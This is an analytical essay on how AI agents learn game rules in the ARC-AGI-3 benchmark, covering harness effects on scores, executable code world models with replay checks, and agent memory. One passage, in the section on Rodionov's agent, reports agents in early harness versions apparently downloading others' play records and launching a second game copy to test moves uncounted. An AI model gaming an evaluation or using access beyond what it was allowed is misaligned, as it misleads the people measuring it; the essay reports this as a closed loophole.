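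The most common pattern was that an agent observed something correctly but never turned it into a useful rule. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour or dip the paint. It could apparently predict what each key would do, but it never worked out how to use them together to reproduce the picture, and it scored 0%.

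A second pattern was a false analogy to a familiar game. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, which is about combining keys, for Breakout, an arcade game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. It also scored 0%. In other games, the models thought they were playing Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong. An analogy can suggest good hypotheses, but it also determines which actions seem worth testing. A player looking for a paddle and a ball won't run the experiment that shows how the keys combine, just as an agent that assumes any one blicket is enough has no reason to test pairs.

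Models also won levels without understanding them. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported the active character. The level could be won with either this theory or the right one, so winning it did not show that the theory was correct. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things. Opus changed its theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered, scoring 2.04% for the game.

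The two models tended to go wrong in different ways. Opus settled quickly on a theory and acted on it confidently, whereas GPT-5.5 considered more ideas but had trouble committing to one. In ar25, a game of mirrored movement, Opus understood the mirror by its fourth move and won the first level. It also discovered the second level's new mechanic, a mirror line that the player can move, but then invented rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect too, but then considered whether the game was like Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

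Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that encouraged it to describe what it was doing, which may have changed how it played. ARC Prize also gave examples without counting how often each pattern occurred. And a model that fails to apply a rule on the next level may have learned the rule and then forgotten it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82 when OpenAI's harness preserved its reasoning between moves. No leading model on the game's official leaderboard had got past the first level.

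### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The March scores on the semi-private set ranged from 0.1% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. From September, ARC Prize reported results for two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the standard harness as one that carries forward notes the model chose to keep. The other harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations so the model can build on its earlier work.

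| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Opus 5 score and the Fable 5.2 adapter score come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one figure per model without naming the harness. The Opus 5 figure is presumably a standard score, because it predates the adapter results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives Fable's standard score in ARC Prize's 4 December results as 81.2%, so the figure in *Results* is presumably its adapter score. The 4 December results also include both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal notes was the first model to reach 100%.

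Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase for two months. The order of the two December leaders also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard one and slightly behind it on the adapter.

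GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public set (13.33%) than on the semi-private set (7.78%), as Zeng, Wang and colleagues note in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. An agent can also get a high public score without discovering anything. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In August, Bedi (2026) reported in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% when it could learn from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This is good evidence that one model can put what it knows about a game into words that another model can use, but Gemini didn't have to discover the rules itself.

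The improvement hasn't reached every model. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, although it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series. GPT-5.6 similarly scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It doesn't have to find informative examples itself or remember anything from one turn to the next. Models that can infer a rule from good examples evidently can't always find one by playing, although these scores don't distinguish poor exploration from poor memory.

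### Astra's notes and its number of moves

The replays in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* include the notes the model kept while playing. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game. In s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms that change length, it recorded each mechanism's current length and the coordinates of its controls. It also wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In wa30, it noted the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

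These notes contain most of the parts of a world model. The lengths and positions describe a state, the list of controls records which action has which effect, and the plan depends on several of those effects happening in order. For the container in cd82, Opus had a state and the effects of actions, but no plan that relied on a sequence of effects.

A note can be accurate without influencing play, just as a probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. On the standard harness, however, Astra can only retain information by writing it in its notes, so its success there would be hard to explain if it didn't use them. A direct test would be to swap the coordinates of two controls in the notes. If Astra then pressed the wrong control, that would show that the notes guide its moves. It would also be useful to measure how quickly Astra corrected the mistake.

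With the adapter and at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of the levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. Leading models tend either to miss the mechanics altogether or to play about as efficiently as a person once they understand them. ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to solve the games would need far more exploration than people.

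The comparison with people isn't quite even. ARC Prize paid its human players $5 for every game they solved, however many moves they made, and pressing a key to see what happens takes less effort than thinking about it. If each move had cost them money, they would probably have made fewer. But the baseline also leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level, so on the hardest levels it describes the more able players.

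Astra also used a lot of computation. Its 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Heavy computation is compatible with having a world model, because an agent that thinks for a long time and makes few moves may well be trying out alternatives in a model, as Craik described. But Astra is efficient only in moves, and its result would look much less impressive if the score counted money.

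### Prediction

Nobody asked Astra to predict the next frame before each move, so the evidence that it could is indirect. Random play almost never wins the later levels, but Astra wins them in about half the moves people need. That leaves few moves for trying things to see what happens, so Astra must be anticipating at least some of the results.

The number of moves spent on exploration would be more informative. For each game, ARC Prize estimated the fewest moves that someone who already understands it would need. People use more on their first attempt, partly because they have to learn the rules. If Astra's move counts were close to the estimated minimum from the first level, it would have known most of the rules almost immediately, either from the first frame or from its training. If it used many extra moves at first and few later, it would have learned the rules by playing. ARC Prize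 instead compared Astra with the median player, which can't distinguish between these cases.

Recorded predictions would work especially well in these games because the same action in the same state always has the same result. A failed prediction therefore proves that something is wrong with the agent's rules or with its idea of the state. In some of its runs with a code sandbox, Astra used a program it had written to compare predictions with observations.

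### Transfer

Astra's adapter score of 99.9% implies that it finished every level of every semi-private game. Missing only the last level of one six-level game would have lowered that game's score by 28.6 percentage points and the average over 55 games by about half a point. Because ARC Prize caps each game at 100%, fast play elsewhere couldn't have made up the difference.

This is strong evidence that Astra can apply rules to new situations, because the later levels combine earlier mechanics in new layouts. An agent with only a list of successful moves would fail when the layout changed. Opus in ka59 is an example of an agent whose theory covers only the first level.

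It is less clear how much Astra relied on what it had learned on earlier levels, because it might have quickly worked out each level from scratch. To find out, researchers could start a new copy of the agent on level 5 without any notes and count how many more moves it needs than the original.

The games also don't test whether an agent can use its knowledge for a different purpose. In ARC-AGI-3, unlike in WorldTest, the agent always plays to win and learns the rules while doing so. Someone who understood how the container in cd82 works could produce any picture on request, or deliberately produce a wrong one. An agent might win every level without being able to do this, though that seems unlikely for an agent with notes as detailed as Astra's.

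### Were the games new to the model?

ARC Prize kept the semi-private games secret, so a model can't have learned their rules from the internet. Testing a model requires sending the games to the company that runs it, which ARC Prize acknowledges as a small risk. Training on similar games is a more serious possibility, because it needs no leak. A company could have a model generate thousands of games in the same format, let it play them, and train it on the successful attempts.

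The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that something like this had already happened with the two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. During a test on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are the colours the benchmark uses, but the prompt hadn't mentioned the colours or the benchmark, so the model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. This doesn't show that it had seen the hidden puzzles, or that GPT-6 Astra trained on anything resembling ARC-AGI-3, but outsiders can't rule out either possibility because they can't inspect the training data of either model.

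Even if Astra did practise on similar games, it would still have had to work out which rules applied in each new one, because the 64 by 64 grid isn't labelled with them. But choosing among known rules is much easier than thinking of a new one. If a model had learned 1,000 mechanics and treated them as equally likely, it would have about 10 bits of uncertainty, so ten well-chosen yes-or-no experiments could identify the right one. A single frame can provide far more information than a yes or no, so a few moves might be enough. A model that had never seen the mechanic could make the same moves and learn little from them.

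That would be real learning from experiments, but training would have contributed a lot to it. People also draw on earlier experience. The adults who set the human baseline had spent decades handling objects, and many had presumably played video games. But they hadn't practised on thousands of games in this format. If Astra had, its lead over them in moves would be a poor measure of how fast it learns something new.

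Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort don't settle the question. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% on the adapter, perhaps because training had prepared it so well for such games that it hardly needed to think. But it could have worked things out in the text of its replies, which the setting doesn't prevent, and it scored only 35.2% on the standard harness at the same setting.

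The competition provides a partial check because it uses the fully private games and the entries are open-source programs that can run offline. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. This setup rules out a company seeing the games in advance through its own servers, but entrants are still expected to prepare for games of this type. A better test would use unannounced games in a different format, with different controls and no coloured grid. If training on similar games explains the high scores, scores should fall sharply on that test.

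### What the games leave out

ARC Prize describes Astra's result as a major milestone but not as proof of general intelligence. Its main reservations are that the games are deterministic, have fixed rules and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027 and will include tasks that require new ideas.

Because the games are deterministic, a single clean trial can refute a rule. If a key rotates a container once, it will do so again in the same state. One surprising result from a flaky test proves very little by comparison. The games also change only when the player acts, whereas a live server keeps changing while an agent thinks. All the evidence comes from the player's own moves, so the games don't contain the skewed records that every agent in CausalGame failed to handle.

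A fixed goal also helps. Finishing a level confirms that the player has found the right goal, even if its theory of the controls is wrong, whereas a coding agent can pass a test suite without having found the right goal.

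## Writing the world model down as a program

An ARC-AGI-3 score shows that an agent won, but researchers have to infer from its moves what it expected each move to do. A coding agent can make this explicit by writing its theory of the game as a program that takes a state and an action and computes the next state. Anyone can then run the program on a situation the agent has never met and see what it predicts. As *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) points out, researchers can also check directly whether such a program is coherent. With a neural network, they have to infer this from its behaviour, as Vafa and colleagues did when they reconstructed a street map from the taxi routes a network produced.

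### The loop

Systems that work this way differ in their details, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Record every transition: the state, the action and the state that followed.
2. Write a program that predicts the next state from the current state and the action.
3. Run a replay check, comparing the program's output with every recorded transition.
4. If anything differs, repair the program and repeat the whole check.
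5. Simplify the program and make sure it still passes.
6. Search inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
7. Carry out that plan one action at a time, comparing each result with the prediction.
8. At the first difference, stop, add the new transition to the record and go back to step 4.

Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Twin*, state the replay check as a condition on the program T̂ and the record D:

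T̂(s, a) = s′ for every (s, a, s′) in D

Their harness submits a move to the real game only after the program meets this condition. It then looks for a plan by breadth-first search, which tries every one-move plan, then every two-move plan, and so on up to a limit. The search runs in ordinary Python and uses no language model calls or moves in the real game. Of the moves the agent chose, 92.9% followed a route it had already tried in the program, so the agent was clearly using the program to guide its play.

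### Two rounds of a small game

Suppose a game consists of a row of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7. The player starts on cell 0, a grey square is on cell 3, and cell 6 has a mark on it. There is one key. The agent presses it twice, and the player moves to cell 1 and then to cell 2. The agent writes this program for what a press does:

```
def step(player, square):
    return player + 1, square
```

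The program reproduces both records. The agent guesses that it will win by standing on the mark and plans four more presses. According to the program, the first press should put the player on cell 3, on top of the grey square. Instead, the player moves to cell 3 and the square moves to cell 4. The agent stops there, leaving three planned presses unused.

The program had passed its replay check because the cell in front of the player was empty in both records. At least three programs fit the enlarged record:

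- Special case: if the player is on cell 2 and the square on cell 3, both move. Otherwise, only the player moves.
- Pushing: if the square is directly in front of the player, both move. Otherwise, only the player moves.
- Counting: the player moves on every press, and the square moves on every third press.

The agent chooses the pushing program and plans three presses to get the player to the mark. After the first press, the player is on cell 4 and the square is on cell 5, as the program predicted. The other two programs predicted that the square would stay on cell 4, so the result rules out both. After the second press, the player is on cell 5 and the square is on cell 6, again as predicted, but the level ends one press earlier than planned. The agent had assumed that the player had to reach the mark, but the goal was only to push the square onto it.

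Goals are harder to learn than movements because the agent sees what a move does every time it makes one, but sees what counts as winning only when it completes a level. Skoutnev and colleagues therefore keep the goal in a separate function. Their agent proposes a goal before it has won any level, plans a route to it and rules it out if reaching it doesn't end the level. The first goal it proposed was right on 156 of the 179 levels it cleared. A wrong guess also leaves the rest of the program intact, as it should in a world model that can serve different goals.

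### Why shorter programs are better bets

Any finite record fits an unlimited number of programs, including one that simply stores the record and looks up the answers. That program would pass every replay check but couldn't predict anything new. Agents therefore need another way to choose between programs, and the usual one is to prefer the shortest. The principle of minimum description length makes this precise. In its simplest version, which Grünwald (2004), in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, calls crude two-part MDL, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

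L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis down, and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. A program that reproduces every transition makes L(D | H) zero. A program that gets a few transitions wrong needs a list of corrections. If each correction takes 20 bits and a new rule that covers them all takes 100, the list is shorter for three exceptions but the rule is shorter for six. In the small game, the special case and the pushing rule are about the same length after one push. A second push requires another special case but no change to the pushing rule.

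A short program that matches the agent's records deserves more trust than a long one because there are fewer short programs that could match by luck. Suppose the agent has 30 records and every wrong program has an even chance of matching each one. A wrong program then has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching them all. There are only about 2 million possible programs of up to 20 bits, so one that passes is very unlikely to have done so by luck. There are about 2 trillion programs of up to 40 bits, and roughly 2,000 wrong ones could pass. Real programs are far longer, but a record of a 64-by-64 grid also tests far more than one yes-or-no prediction.

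The agent can't always choose between programs by length. The counting program is about as short as the pushing program, so the agent needed another press to tell them apart. Which program is shorter can also depend on the programming language, although this matters less as the record grows.

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simplifying a world model's rules helps. Its system collects rules while it plays and later merges them into more general ones. In the game lp85, it replaced eleven rules about four kinds of button with a single rule, that every button rearranges the tiles. In ls20, the researchers froze the rules and tested them on screens the system hadn't seen. The simplified rules accepted at least 99.47% of genuine transitions, while the original rules accepted 67% to 70%.

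A rule could also accept more transitions just by becoming vaguer, so Pan and colleagues corrupted some recorded transitions and required the simplified rules to reject every corrupted one that the originals had rejected. The merged rule for lp85 rejected all 55 of these and 21 more corrupted transitions. The ls20 comparison covers only one game, but it is direct evidence that shorter rules can predict new situations better.

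### From WorldCoder to Rodionov's agent

Tang, Key and Ellis introduced the basic method in 2024 with WorldCoder, an agent that writes a Python program modelling how its environment changes and what it rewards. WorldCoder plans with this program and repairs it whenever an observation contradicts it. Its planning is optimistic, meaning that among programs that fit its past observations, it favours one that predicts a reward, which encourages it to explore. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this method with systems in which the language model itself simulates the world. WorldCoder's language model writes a simulation that can then run without the model. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Merler and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach that uses a tree search to improve the code.

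In the spring of 2026, Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, adapted the method for ARC-AGI-3 in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026). Rodionov gave Codex empty templates for the program, a replay checker and a tool that carries out plans and stops at the first wrong prediction. The harness repeatedly prompted the agent to replace special cases with shared rules, rather than measuring description length. With GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it finished eight and scored 41.29%.

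Results varied a lot between games. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on ft09, where clicks recolour tiles, while the generally stronger GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes committed to a wrong program too early and kept refining it. He suggests having several agents develop rival programs. The agent also had direct access to the game, so it could bypass the tool that checked its plans.

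Earlier versions of the harness had more serious leaks. One agent appears to have downloaded a record of how others had played, and another apparently started a second copy of the game. A second copy would have made a world model unnecessary, because the agent could have tried out moves there without their counting. Rodionov closed these loopholes and left the affected runs out of the results.

### When plain notes are enough

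That first agent combined several mechanisms, so its score couldn't show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models*, added them one at a time. All four variants could write and run Python, but they had different obligations:

- Text: keep a written description of the game.
- Program: also maintain a simulator and planner, in any form.
- Simplified: also respond to regular prompts to simplify them.
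- Checked: also use fixed templates, reproduce every recorded frame exactly and run the supplied replay checker after each change.

The table shows their scores on the 25 public games, in percent. "Xhigh" and "max" are the higher settings for reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
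| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

The checked variant came first in every row. If the four variants were equally good, it would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming first in all four of the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 rows, so its advantage is probably real. But some of that advantage may come from the fixed templates, which Rodionov introduced together with the replay check. The checked variant also used two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text variant in most settings.

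Requiring a program but no replay check was less useful. With GPT-5.5, the text variant beat the program variant at both effort levels, perhaps because maintaining a simulator distracted from playing. Simplifying helped in three of the four settings and hurt in the weakest one, GPT-5.4 at high effort. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might damage an incomplete model.

Each score comes from one attempt at each game, so small gaps mean little. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the checked agent scored 4.76% on a game where the text agent scored 90.56%. In a run that Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, a checked agent used 1,008 moves on a level that takes people 61. Rodionov calls this tunnel vision. After failed attempts, a later version of the harness prompted the agent to consider what it might be missing. The score with GPT-5.5 at xhigh rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, but other changes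 to the harness may have contributed.

At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, completed all 183 levels with both the text and checked variants. The text variant used 10,111 moves and the checked variant 7,758, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. Sol may still have used a world model in the text variant, even an executable one, because it could write short programs, reuse code from earlier in the conversation and check its own predictions. Rodionov suggests that agents may do such checks when they are uncertain, but did not test this.

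In *Twin*, Skoutnev and colleagues report that Sol scored 61.1% in an ordinary coding harness and 93.3% in theirs, which has a compulsory replay check. Rodionov's text agent scored 92.3% on the same games with the same model and no such check. The harnesses differ in many other ways, but a score this high evidently doesn't require a compulsory check.

Rodionov did not test the models on held-out games, meaning games kept secret from both the developers and the models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out after the public games, so their training could have included information about the games. This is less likely for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Skoutnev and colleagues give its training cutoff as February 2026, a month before the games' release. Rodionov's harness also hid the names of the games and the benchmark, but a model could still recognise a game from its pictures.

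### Programs that nobody asked for

PRO-LONG, a harness from Duke University (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives agents fewer instructions. It records every action and frame in one log file, which the agent can search with code. The prompt, about 30 lines long, suggests parsing the frames with code and forming testable hypotheses, but it doesn't ask for a simulator or a replay check.

Some agents wrote both anyway. In one game, an agent using Claude Fable 5 replayed the logged actions through its own simulator, compared the predicted frames with the real ones and revised a rule. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, agents using GPT-5.5 wrote functions for how the blocks move, extended them as later levels added switches, and then searched for routes, some more than 50 moves long. These agents scored 100% in all five runs, while agents without the log averaged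 34.2%.

The agents without the log could also write Python, so the difference came from having a complete record. Without one, an agent can only replay what it happened to save. Across all 25 games, the log raised GPT-5.5's score from 24.0% to 41.2%. Rodionov's first agent, which had about 600 lines of instructions on building a world model, scored 45.1% under the same limit of 500 moves per game but used 5.8 times as many tokens.

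ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote maze_solver.py to find its way around. It then added combat_solver.py for the combat rules and patrol_solver.py to predict the patrols' movements. A fourth script, sync_state.py, compared Astra's predictions with what it observed. With these scripts, Astra had in effect built much of the standard loop itself. ARC Prize describes the tools but doesn't measure how much each one helped, so this is only weak evidence that Astra needs them.

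### Marcus's case for symbolic models

Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI systems need symbolic world models, in which separate, explicit symbols stand for objects, properties and rules. He often uses chess as an example. A conventional chess program stores the position of every piece and checks each move against the rules, so it doesn't lose track of the board. Language models can output the rules correctly but then break them, and in August 2025 Marcus reported that GPT-5 still had trouble following them.

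In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, the writer Scott Alexander argued that a model's mistakes don't show that it lacks a world model. In his view, people don't have neat world models either, but messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. A model that makes silly mistakes may then have a poor version of the same patterns, and it could improve without a new component.

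Both of them can cite Astra's play as evidence. When ARC Prize published Astra's notes from the game s5i5, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models. The notes support his claim that such models are useful, but they are weaker support for the claim that developers have to build them in, because Astra wrote its own. As Marcus complains, little is publicly known about how Astra works, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI added anything designed to help it write such models.

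Marcus calls his reaction very tentative and says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects Astra to do best where it can check its answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Executable world models have a similar limitation. Skoutnev and colleagues note that their method assumes an environment that is roughly deterministic and simple enough to describe in a program. Even a program that perfectly described a flaky test would fail an exact replay check.

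Pan and colleagues provide some evidence about robustness within the games. They froze the rules their system had learned for ft09 and secretly changed what a click does. The rules rejected all 4,031 altered transitions, though the change was easy to detect because each click now altered at least 110 cells instead of 38. On two sets of rearranged layouts in lp85, the frozen rules correctly predicted the next arrangement of tiles in all 4,160 cases.

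The same researchers also asked agents to prove that a level is impossible, which ordinary play doesn't require. They gave agents two levels of the game sc25 with slightly too few moves to win. Their system, using a proof checker, produced a valid proof in all six of its runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra produced none in twelve. But a proof only establishes what follows from the rules the system has learned. In two of the six runs, those rules were wrong, and the system had proved that winning takes more moves than it does. After the researchers told it that it was possible to win in fewer moves, it corrected the rules and proved the right minimum.

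Pan and colleagues report a score of 99.9 on the public games, with fewer than half the moves people needed. This result isn't comparable with a first attempt, because in 22 of the 25 games the winning run followed earlier sessions in the same game. The system used 24,604 moves when exploration is included, which is more than the human baseline.

### Whose model it is

A program saved in a file is outside the language model, but it may still be part of the agent. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* notes that textbooks place the world model inside the agent, as the simulator it plans with. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) assigns writing the code to the language model and running it to the world model. If a coding agent is the whole system of language model, loop and files, a program it uses to plan is as much a part of the agent as its context is.

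The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people in 1998. Their example was a man with memory loss who writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries, readily consults and trusts. They argued that the notebook functions as his memory and should count as part of his mind. By this standard, a program is part of the agent if the agent runs it before every move, but not if the agent wrote it once and never opened it again.

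How much credit the language model deserves depends on what the harness supplies. In *Twin*, the language model writes the rules of the game, but the harness enforces the replay check, searches for plans and suggests possible goal states, so both contribute to the result. PRO-LONG supplies a log and ordinary coding tools, so a simulator written there is much more clearly the language model's own work. ARC Prize still describes Astra's results in PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people it tested had no computer to program.

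A more elaborate harness doesn't always help. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, Tufa Labs reports that its hand-built tools made its agent worse. It attributes the agent's improvement to better language models and the ability to process images.

Fox and colleagues tested how much an agent depends on its own files. After each call to the model, they deleted everything GPT-5.5 had saved, including any simulator, but kept the log. Its score hardly changed, from 41.2% to 40.7%. The agent could apparently rebuild what it needed from the log or from whatever remained in its context. When the agent had no log, deleting the files lowered its score from 24.0% to 19.9%.

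## What agents remember from their experiments

Deleting GPT-5.5's files barely lowered its score because a log of the game remained. Deleting the log and the context too would have erased everything the agent had found out, because the language model's weights didn't change during the game. Richard Sutton, whose program Dyna learned a maze by moving around in it, thinks a system like this isn't learning from experience.

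Richard Sutton made the argument in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In his view, a system that learns from experience predicts what its actions will lead to, observes what happens, and changes when its prediction is wrong. A language model can answer a question about what will happen next, but Sutton said it "will not change" if something else happens. He thinks this matters because the world is too big to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues. A machine that learned continually would store that knowledge in its weights.

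Patel replied that models already adjust in context, for example when one abandons a failing approach to a maths problem. Sutton repeated that models make no changes in response to what happens, which, taken literally, is wrong about coding agents. An agent that expects a column called "Price", finds only "prix" and corrects its script has changed its behaviour in response to a surprise. Sutton also complained that a language model never finds out what the right thing to say was, which fits a chatbot better than an agent that gets test results.

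Sutton's stronger point is about how long such a change lasts. Five months earlier, he and David Silver had accepted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system can adapt in context as well as by updating its weights, but they objected that language models typically carry little or no information from one episode to the next. Researchers can test this by checking whether a surprising result still affects an agent's predictions a hundred actions later, or in its next session. If it does, the agent has learned something from the result, wherever the information is stored. Information stored in weights can also be lost, because, as Sutton points out, training a network on something new often interferes catastrophically with what it had already learned.

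### What each kind of memory loses

Suppose an agent is studying the made-up scheduler with forty undocumented rules. In its third experiment, it finds that cancelling a job restarts the previous one. Two hundred commands later, it needs to cancel a job. How much it remembers of the earlier result depends on how the harness handles the record of its experiments.

| Method | What the model sees | What it loses |
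|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every command and its output | Nothing on record, until the context is full |
| Truncation | Only the latest commands and outputs | The cancellation experiment, because it came early |
| Retained reasoning | Its earlier private reasoning as well as its actions | Little, within the length limit. Without this setting, it loses its reasons for each experiment and any conclusions it didn't write down |
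| Compaction | A summary, perhaps with the last few commands | Details that seemed unimportant when it wrote the summary |
| Written notes | Whatever it chose to save and remembers to read | Everything else |

Keeping the full history is expensive, even if it seems safest. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured three open-weight models in *You don't need long context* and found that each new token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token context window as with a 16,000-token one.

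They also describe a task on which any summary of fixed length must eventually fail. An agent uses a tool to toss a coin many times and later has to report the outcome of one particular toss. Each toss adds one bit of information, so the summary eventually has to leave out some outcomes. The remedy is to keep the complete record in a file the agent can search.

Experiments on a system with rules are easier to summarise than coin tosses, because one rule can replace all the results it explains. In the small game with the grey square, "each press moves the player one cell" perfectly summarised the first two presses. Then the grey square moved, and the agent had to check its new rules against the old results. It couldn't have run this replay check if it had kept only the original rule.

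Repeated compaction adds to the loss, because each summary is partly a summary of the last one. *CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids this by discarding the old summary and compacting only the latest work. The cancellation experiment would then survive the first compaction but not the second, unless it had come up again in between. A summary can also make a guess look like a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) therefore checks whether each entry comes from the environment's output or from existing memory, and removes unsupported reasoning.

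How much this matters in practice depends on the task. In their most extreme test, Belcak and colleagues cleared the agent's context after every action, keeping only the task and a short written state that the agent updated after seeing each result. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 70.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified this way, compared with 70.0% with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 84.4% to 82.4%, and it solved three fewer of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench.

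Those agents could safely forget a lot, because an edited file stays edited and they could rerun any test whose result they had forgotten. Many of these bugs can also be fixed with few experiments, as Lin and colleagues found when they banned execution. So the result shows that strong models can choose what to carry forward during a repair, but a task that depended on dozens of earlier experiments would be a harder test.

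In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss in performance with a different model, MiniMax-M3, in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated applications. Here too, agents can look up most things again. Summaries did no better than dropping the oldest messages, except at the tightest context limit, where the agent completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% when the oldest messages were dropped.

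The same researchers measured whether recent results still influenced the agent after compaction, which is close to Sutton's question. They gave the model different versions of the same history, sampled its next action 24 times for each, and calculated how far its choices diverged from those it made with the full history. The divergence was 0.149 when they kept the latest work word for word, 0.233 when they included it in the summary, and 0.289 when they left it out. By this measure, the summary preserved only about 40% of the word-for-word record's influence.

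At each of 590 compaction points, Min and colleagues then restored the same state and let the agent continue with the context from either before or after compaction. With the compacted context, the agent's next action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail, and it later repeated more of its earlier lookups. The researchers can't fully tell whether the summary left out the relevant facts or the agent had them and didn't use them.

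### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI found that memory settings had a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn.

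The weights were the same in both conditions. OpenAI didn't report a separate score for each setting, so it isn't clear how much each contributed, but together they accounted for nearly two-thirds of the higher score.

This weakens some earlier conclusions that models couldn't learn a game's rules. In the spring, ARC Prize saw replays in which models observed an effect correctly but didn't turn it into a useful rule, and others in which GPT-5.5 switched between theories. A model that formed a good theory but lost it before its next move would look much the same. The replays show that the model and harness together failed, but they are poor evidence about which was responsible.

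The experiment doesn't fully overturn the verdicts. OpenAI reran only Sol, so the result doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 would have gained. Sol's 38.3% was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. Better memory also wouldn't necessarily stop a model from mistaking a game about keys for Breakout, and it might even help the model persist in that mistake.

It is also hard to predict from the public games what Sol would have scored on the hidden ones. ARC Prize described the public games as the easier set in its March paper, but its current testing policy describes them as the harder set.

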